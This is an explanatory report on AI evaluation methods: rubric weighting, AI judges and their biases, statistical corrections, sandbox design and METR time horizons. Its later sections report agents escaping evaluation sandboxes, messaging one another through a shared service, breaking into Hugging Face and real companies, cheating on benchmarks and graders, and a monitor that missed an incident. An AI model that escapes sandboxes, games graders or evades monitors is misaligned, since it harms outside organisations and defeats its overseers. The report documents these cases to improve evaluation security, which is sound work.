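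The weights in a rubric can decide which of two answers scores higher. For a question about severe chest pain, a doctor might give a chatbot's answer 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for using plain language. An answer that does only the first gets 10 of 15 points, or 67%, while an answer that does only the other two gets 33%. If all three items had equal weight, the scores would be reversed.

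HealthBench applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, HealthBench's developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and physicians wrote the rubrics. The best models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information. A total score can hide such failures because points for style can offset a missed warning, so evaluators should report the critical criteria separately.

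*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used much longer rubrics to grade AI agents on reproducing 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. Each rubric is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper, the level below covers the paper's main contributions, and the bottom level contains single requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 bottom-level requirements in total, with between 69 and 1,963 per paper.

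Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors checked it. The whole process took several weeks per paper. The agents never saw the rubrics.

A grader passes or fails each requirement at the lowest level of the rubric, and every branch above gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If one branch has a weight of 3 and a score of 50%, and another has a weight of 1 and a score of 100%, the branch above them gets (3 × 50 + 1 × 100) / 4 = 62.5%. The final score is the average over papers, so each paper counts equally, however long its rubric is.

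Each requirement at the lowest level of the rubric tests whether the agent wrote the right code, whether that code ran, or whether its results matched the paper's. Starace and colleagues included the first two kinds to give credit for partial progress. The best agent in their main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. It met 35.4% of the requirements for code, but only 1.8% of those for running it and 0.7% of those for matching results, so the overall score does not mean that it reproduced a fifth of the findings.

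### Giving the work to an AI judge

Grading one PaperBench submission can take an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an AI judge. For each lowest-level requirement in the rubric, the judge receives the paper, the requirement and the relevant submission files, then returns a pass or fail with reasons. Using OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge costs about $66 per submission, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert.

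To check the judge, they built a separate test set called JudgeEval. It contains attempts to reproduce five papers, and people graded every requirement in them. The researchers ran each candidate judge on the same attempts and compared its verdicts with the human ones. They used these measures:

- Precision is the share of requirements passed by the judge that people also passed.
- Recall is the share of requirements passed by people that the judge also passed.
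- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The o3-mini judge reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. OpenAI's larger o1 model reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. o3-mini scored highest when grading whether results matched (0.94) and lowest when grading code (0.72). Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned nearly all its points for code, so its score depended mostly on the judge's least reliable grades.

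JudgeEval treats the human grades as correct, so any disagreement between the judge and a person counts as the judge's error. Some of the attempts are also modified versions of the authors' code, which may differ from what agents write. Starace and colleagues suggest also testing judges on work designed to fool them.

### Measuring agreement

Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for GDPval from GPT-5. A verdict is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. If *H* is an expert's verdict and *A* is the automated grader's, their agreement on one piece of work is

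1 − |*H* − *A*|

A pair of verdicts scores 0 if they are opposite and 0.5 if only one is a tie. The automated grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% agreement among the experts.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Cohen's kappa is a common way to allow for agreement by luck:

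κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their pass rates but gave verdicts at random. Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 80 of 100 answers, and agree on 70 passes and 10 fails, so *p*ₒ is 80%. By chance, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so *p*ₑ is 68% and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375.

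| Invented judge | Answers the expert passes | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all 100 answers | 80 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Passes 80, including 70 the expert passes | 80 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| Passes 50, including 40 the expert passes | 50 | 80% | 50% | 0.6 |

All three judges agree with the expert 80% of the time, but the first can't tell good work from bad. Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad work in the sample, so kappas from an easy benchmark and a hard one aren't comparable.

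Weighted kappa would have shown how much of the agreement was due to chance. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less directly applicable because their verdicts fall on a three-step scale, but the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, as their own measure does.

### Why experts' disagreement sets a ceiling

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that nobody declares a tie, and that each expert is right with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

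*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

For this to equal 70.8%, as in GDPval, *q* must be about 82%. A perfect judge would then agree with a randomly chosen expert only 82% of the time, and the expert's errors in the other 18% of cases would look like the judge's. On the same assumptions, the automated grader's 65.7% agreement implies it is right about 74% of the time, so the 5-point gap in agreement corresponds to a gap of about 8 points in accuracy.

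A perfect judge will agree more often with the majority of several experts than with a single expert. If three experts are each right 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 91% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with it equally often. This works only if the experts disagree because some of them made mistakes. If they disagree because their tastes differ, adding experts won't reveal a right answer, and the evaluator should report how opinion divides.

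Agreement between AI judges can't replace this check. In *Joules-to-GDP*, three judges each received a GDPval task, its rubric and two anonymized pieces of work, and any two judges gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. Models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, so its false rejection rate *r* is 10% and its false acceptance rate *f* is 20%. If half of one system's work is good, the judge passes 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of it. If 70% of a second system's work is good, the judge passes 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. The measured gap between the two systems is 14 points, while the true gap is 20.

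The formula from the first section, with *a* for the true share of good work, explains why:

score = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f* = *f* + *a*(1 − *r* − *f*)

Each extra point of good work adds only 1 − *r* − *f* points to the score, here 0.7, and 20 × 0.7 = 14. Solving for *a* gives the correction:

*a* = (score − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

For the first system, *a* is (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 50%, and for the second it is (0.69 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 70%. The raw score is too high for the first system and too low for the second. With these error rates, the raw score equals *a* only when *a* is 67%.

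Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to AI judges. To estimate *r* and *f*, an evaluator has experts grade a calibration set, which is a sample of work that the judge also grades. The uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected score. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give its variance as

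[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *a*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (1 − *r* − *f*)²

where *s* is the raw score, *n* is the number of answers the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers from the first system, and the calibration set has 100 of each kind. The corrected score is 50%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 8.3 points. An evaluator who treated the judge as perfect would report 55% plus or minus 3.1, an interval that excludes the truth.

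The evaluator might do better without the judge. With only expert grades of 200 random answers from this system, the interval would be plus or minus 6.9 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge is worth using on these terms. If its two error rates are equal, it must be right at least 85% of the time to beat the same number of expert grades alone, even if it grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

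An AI judge can still save money if the evaluator reuses one calibration set for many systems, but this requires the judge's error rates to be the same for all of them.

### When the error rates differ between models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this using questions from MMLU-Pro, where the answer key shows which verdicts are wrong. He compared two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, he got these results:

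| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, with separate calibration for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The wrong model came out ahead on the raw verdicts, and the correction made the error much larger. The correction divides by 1 − *r* − *f*, which is zero when a judge can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. When the judge is poor, dividing by such a small number turns a small mismatch between the models into a large error.

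PPI++ starts with the true grades for a sample of one model's own answers. It then adjusts their average using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers, giving those verdicts less weight the worse the judge is. In biology, PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead. In mathematics, where the models were practically tied, the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, while PPI++ gave it a lead of 0.9 points, with an interval that included a tie. PPI++ costs more because each new model needs its own calibration set.

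### Position, length and family

Error rates can differ between models because judges respond to features other than quality. To test for this, an evaluator changes one such feature and counts how many verdicts change. Some verdicts also change when a judge gets the same prompt again, so *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) subtracts the share that changes on repetition. If 12% of verdicts change when two answers swap places and 4% change on repetition, the excess is 8 percentage points. The paper calls the effect a bias only when the whole 95% interval for the excess lies above 5 points.

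Early AI judges often showed position bias, preferring an answer because it came first or because it came second. The usual protection is to run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 language models in their study hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and the swap affected all eight. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone also cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models, so evaluators will be tempted to switch to them, and should repeat the bias tests if they do.

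**Length.** *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found them even more vulnerable to length than to position. Some strongly favoured longer answers. Other judges might penalise padding, so Lukassen and colleagues ran separate tests, padding the worse answer to catch judges that reward length and the better answer to catch judges that penalise it. An evaluator who runs only one of these tests can miss the bias.

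An AI judge may also favour its own work, or that of other models from the same developer. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to score their own answers higher. GDPval's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it graded OpenAI's stronger models. Rubrics don't necessarily prevent this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found the same preference in grading with rubrics.

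However, an AI judge's high grade for a model from its own family may be deserved. *Who Judges Matters* uses a crossed design, in which judges from different families grade the same work. Suppose a judge from developer A gives A's model 70% and B's model 60%, while a judge from developer B gives the same models 66% and 64%. A's lead is 10 points with the first judge and 2 with the second, so the judge's origin accounts for a difference of 8 points. These grades alone can't show which judge is biased, but expert grades or tasks with checkable answers can.

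AI judges don't always favor models from their own family. Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put Qwen 11.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 in biology, although Gemma 3 was actually better.

### What to publish about a grader

Fiedler's checklist for reports that use AI judges covers error rates, calibration and uncertainty. Together with the checks for bias and for disagreement between experts, it suggests that a builder should publish:

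- the judge's exact version, its prompt and settings, and the rubric, or a sample of the rubric if publishing all of it would help developers train for the test
- how many pieces of work experts graded, how the builder chose them, and how often experts agreed with one another on the same pieces
- a table of the judge's verdicts against the experts' for each model and each type of criterion, which lets readers calculate both error rates and kappa
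- raw and corrected scores, with intervals that include the uncertainty from calibration
- the effects of swapping the order of answers, changing their length and using a judge from another developer
- any tasks the grader couldn't handle (GDPval's couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220, partly because it had no internet access and could run only Python)

If the error rates clearly differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

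## Building the environment in which the system is tested

A model that only answers questions needs little more than a connection to the harness. An agent also needs a computer, on which it installs software, runs programs and changes files over many turns. If the agent fails because the computer ran out of memory, or succeeds because someone left the answer on the disk, the score partly measures the environment.

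### One run, step by step

Every attempt should start from the same state. Evaluators usually store an image, a copy of the sandbox's files and installed software, and create a fresh container from it each time. They also have to check what the image contains. SWE-bench's tasks come from past repairs, so a project's version history may include the repair. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger models on SWE-bench. The model's test environment still contained the full version history, and the model had read existing solutions there.

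The scaffold gives the agent its tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and the evaluator limits how much time, money and computing power each attempt may use. These limits can decide whether a result counts. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős's first problem, for example, didn't count because it went over budget.

Memory limits are less visible. Container systems have one setting for the memory they guarantee to a task and another for the amount at which they stop it. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a command line, recommends resources for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company first used the recommended amount for both settings, so a momentary spike in memory use ended the attempt. As many as 6% of tasks failed this way, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.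 Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, including these three:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No difference beyond chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Between the threefold limit and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from an infrastructure error had succeeded, more than 2 points of the rise must have had another cause. More memory let agents use approaches that had been impossible before, which made the test easier. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard tools and run out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others program the mathematics themselves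 and need very little memory, so which model does better on that task depends on the memory limit.

Anthropic recommends setting separate values for the guarantee and the limit, close enough that scores at the two don't differ by more than chance. For Terminal-Bench, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic also advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points on an agent benchmark until they know the set-ups matched.

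During each attempt, the harness should log every prompt, response, command and error, along with the versions of the model, scaffold, image and tests. Epoch AI publishes the task definitions for several of its evaluations and plans to link each run to the exact version of its code.

The logs let an evaluator separate the system's failures from the infrastructure's. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks, solves 300, fails 170 and loses 30 to crashes. Its score is 60% if crashes count as failures and 63.8% if the evaluator leaves them out. If the agent would have solved all 30, its score should have been 66%. Running the crashed tasks again usually gives the right score, but if the agent caused the crash, it gets an extra attempt that other agents don't. Leaving crashes out can also make a system's score too high. In Anthropic's experiment, most attempts that crashed under the strict limit would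 have failed anyway.

Some tasks never run. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of problems with its infrastructure. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results for the 484 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own machines. If a model solved 334 of 477 tasks, its developer would report 70%, but the score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

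### How far the set-up moves scores

Epoch compared results for the same models under different set-ups. This table combines its findings with Anthropic's. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and in tau-bench an agent handles requests from simulated customers.

| What changed | Benchmark | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, for GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
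| Scaffold, for Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Company hosting the model, for GLM-4.6 | GPQA-Diamond | About 40 points |
| Programming interface, for a MiniMax model | tau-bench | 23 points (MiniMax's own figure) |
| Resource limits, for a Claude model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points |
| Five times the memory | SWE-bench | 1.5 points |
| Prompt and randomness setting, for gpt-oss | GPQA-Diamond | 6 points, within chance |

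In the last of these, scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch found that they didn't differ significantly and that repeated runs with a single set-up varied about as much, though the press presented the result as another effect of configuration.

Evaluators can respond to the effect of scaffolds in two ways. They can give every model the same simple scaffold, which makes comparison easier but may suit some models better than others. Or they can use the best available product for each model, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models. This gives a better idea of what each model can do, but the developer may have tuned the product on the benchmark, and the result is harder for others to reproduce. A company choosing a coding assistant should test the whole product it would buy. A researcher comparing models needs the common scaffold, and anyone estimating how dangerous a model could be needs the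 strongest one.

Many companies offer open models through their own servers, and a model's score can depend on which host is used. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through the best hosts and below 40% through the worst. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, returned empty or incomplete answers, or set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. In this test Epoch retried a failed request up to three times before marking the question wrong, so much of the gap probably reflects unreliable service. For the results it publishes, Epoch normally repeats runs until the errors are gone. Hosts served newer models worse than established ones, so errors are most likely just after a release, when most people want to see scores.

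A host can also give wrong results without an error message. Amazon's service, reached through the intermediary OpenRouter, never received the correct setting for how much gpt-oss should reason. The model scored the same at all three reasoning levels, so an evaluator who trusted the result would have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

### Shared tools: Inspect and Vivaria

Few evaluators now write all this software themselves. The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. Epoch uses it for its evaluations and has built some of them on Inspect Evals, a shared collection of ready-made benchmarks. For FrontierMath, Epoch had to write its own task code within Inspect.

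METR built its own evaluation software, Vivaria, in 2023. For its January 2026 estimates of models' time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time), it switched to Inspect and also expanded its task set from 170 to 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, but the new figure alone was not enough to tell whether the tasks or the software had caused the rise.

METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks in both systems.

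| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates in the two systems, and both did better in Vivaria. METR suspects that its scaffold, including the prompts, happened to suit them. Only three tasks showed a significant difference between the systems, no more than chance would produce among so many. When METR ran three of the models on the new tasks in both systems, each model's horizon differed by no more than three minutes between them. METR concluded that most of the changes in its estimates came from the tasks and from random variation. The comparison didn't include GPT-5, so it doesn't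 show how much of the rise in that model's estimate came from the new software.

Anyone who changes a harness can copy this method by running a few models through both versions before switching. A shared framework makes results easier to reproduce, but someone has to maintain it, and a fault in it can affect every organisation that uses it. A shared framework also leaves some of the hardest work to each benchmark's builder. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) finds that the frameworks it examines for testing coding agents isolate the agent but leave builders to protect their own graders.

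### When an agent can reach the answers or the grader

In April 2026 a team at Berkeley published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team's agent looked for weaknesses in each benchmark instead of doing the tasks. It solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer.

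The team's follow-up paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), groups the weaknesses into eight recurring design flaws. The first is a lack of isolation between the agent and the evaluator, which share files or running programs. Other benchmarks leave the reference answers where the agent can read them, give it permissions it doesn't need, or rely on result files from the agent's environment.

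The audit doesn't show that anyone obtained a published score this way, since the team had built its agent to look for such flaws. But IQuest-Coder found its solutions without being built to look for flaws, and some agents on SWE-Bench Pro could also reach existing fixes. CAIS changed its copy of Pro to hide the version history and block access to the sites that host the fixes. It warns that its changes may not be complete and that the official copies may still lack them. Two organisations can therefore report scores on the same benchmark when only one has blocked access to the fixes.

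The remedy for written answers is for the harness to copy them out of the sandbox and grade them somewhere the agent never had access to. Code is harder to grade safely because the grader has to run it, and the program might interfere with its own grading. Even the SWE-bench harness, which applies each patch in a fresh container, uses the log of the tests it runs there to determine whether the patch passed. *Who Grades the Agent?* argues for giving the submitted code and the grader separate privileges. It cites one benchmark that puts the grader outside the sandbox and checks the program's results on hidden data.

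### When an agent can reach the outside world

A leak inside the environment makes a score unreliable, but a leak to the outside can harm people who have nothing to do with the evaluation. Two developers disclosed in July 2026 that this had happened.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off its product safeguards to find out the most the models could do. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the set-up as a "highly isolated environment". Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. Agents could install software only through Artifactory, an internally hosted package service, and agents on separate tasks were supposed to work alone.

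But many runs shared the package service, which had its own internet connection. The agents used it to leave messages for one another. They also exploited previously unknown weaknesses in it to get online, then searched for solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol.

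OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to communicate. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI detected the later activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. The evidence for these earlier events is mainly OpenAI's own account. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

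The choice of tasks also contributed. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may have no known solution. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Models that were allowed to reason at length kept looking for another way in.

The breakout also made the scores unreliable. Most of the agents involved had already got a correct answer by cheating. They carried on because the published version of the grader also checks how an agent found its answer, though OpenAI's version didn't. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have counted these answers as evidence of skill.

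OpenAI has since tightened the environment and the rules for supervising it. Code from high-risk runs must execute in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such runs share. Automated monitors must now read the reasoning of OpenAI's stronger models in every evaluation that uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it improved its monitoring.

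The scaffold may also have mattered. In early tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the scaffold and instructions from its products than when run with the plain ones it uses in research. An evaluator who removes the product scaffold and instructions to measure a model's full ability can therefore make the model more likely to attack outside systems, and needs a stronger sandbox.

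OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The cause was simpler than in OpenAI's case. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner company that had built the environments.

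In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it. The third model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Nobody at Anthropic or its partner had noticed the incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. In August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for even longer. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its cybersecurity evaluations, and found no others as serious.

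Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had reason to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The open internet connection still made the harm possible, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred in a sealed environment.

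Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cyber evaluations and now asks outside evaluators to follow these rules when they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards:

- Allow no outside connection except to the model itself by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
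- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop any run that goes outside its scope.

Live monitoring needs testing too. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour from these incidents. But a separate monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

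### Checks before trusting an environment

The simplest check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should score close to zero. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks. The right outcome in those tasks is probably to leave the customer's booking alone, so an agent can pass them without understanding the airline's rules. If another agent scores 50%, it must have passed some tasks that the do-nothing agent fails. These make up at least 12% of all the tasks, but the score doesn't show how many more there are. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that problems like this can distort estimates of an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. The builder should fix such tasks or report them separately.

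A known correct solution should pass the tests every time. If it fails, the cause may be a missing package, a faulty test or a time limit that is too short. One pass isn't enough to show that the environment works, because some tests give different results on identical code. If a correct solution passes 90% of the time, three runs have a 27% chance of producing at least one failure, and ten runs have a 65% chance.

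That check doesn't show that an agent can find the solution with the tools it has. In May 2026, during training, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to get past the network restrictions. A person who attempts each task in the sandbox, using only the agent's tools, would quickly find this kind of problem.

The evaluator should then try, from inside the sandbox, to reach an outside address, another run, the reference answers and the grader. All attempts should fail. These checks would have revealed Anthropic's open connection, but not the unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's package service. For capable models, Anthropic therefore also recommends having the model under test try to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

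Finally, someone has to read transcripts from a trial run, starting with successes on the hardest tasks and attempts that ended abruptly. If agents cheat in 1% of attempts, a random sample of 300 transcripts has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. Random sampling is unlikely to find much rarer events. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, and a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them. To find events that rare, an evaluator needs to search every transcript automatically for specific signs, such as contact with outside addresses. Evaluators also have to keep the transcripts, because an incident may go unnoticed for months. Anthropic discovered its January incident only in August.

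## Setting the scale with human performance

An evaluation can have sound tasks, an accurate grader and a secure environment and still produce a score that few readers can interpret. A score of 60% on a benchmark depends on how hard the builder made the tasks, and adding 100 easy ones would raise it without any change to the system. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a higher score suggests one system is better than another but doesn't show by how much. A small increase in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

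A human baseline provides a scale for interpreting an AI system's score. The simplest baseline is a human success rate. A system's score of 60% is poor if experienced programmers solve 90% of the same tasks, but very good if they solve 30%. The other kind of baseline is the time people take to complete a task. METR uses it in the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost the chart of these horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development.

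### Timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking out which file in a list contains a script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical 9-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The last seven are machine-learning research problems designed to take a day's work.

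For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals who averaged about five years of relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and paid bonuses for solving a task and for doing it faster than others. METR's own staff did the single-step tasks in a web app built for the purpose, because the usual set-up added seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which was longer than some of the tasks took.

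People spent 2,529 hours on over 800 attempts. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, or 51%. If METR had used that success rate as its scale, a model that solved 60% of these tasks would have appeared to outperform professionals. But many of the failures had little to do with difficulty. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others seem to have got bored or been interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors who were stuck to guess or give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

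METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. Using them properly would require many more attempts at each task, to estimate how people's chance of success grows with time. Leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people try a task, two solve it in 4 and 6 hours, and three give up after 8. METR would give the task a length of 4.9 hours, although most of the group couldn't do it in 8. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to make models look weaker than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that including failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

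METR combines the times from successful human attempts using the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. For times of 1, 1 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 3 hours and 20 minutes, so one slow person has less influence. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does.

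For the seven research problems, people instead had 8 hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the length of these tasks at 8 hours. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours.

### From task lengths to a horizon

The next step is to run a model several times on every task and fit a curve to its successes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve:

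*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the item response theory equation in the section on validity, but task difficulty comes from human times instead of models' answers.

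If a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, its chance of success on a 16-hour task, which is two doublings longer, is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours, or about 48 minutes.

| Task length for a person | Model's chance of success |
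|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon. That is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The 80% figure is more useful to a company that needs reliable work. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of only about 70 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be more sensitive to broken tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

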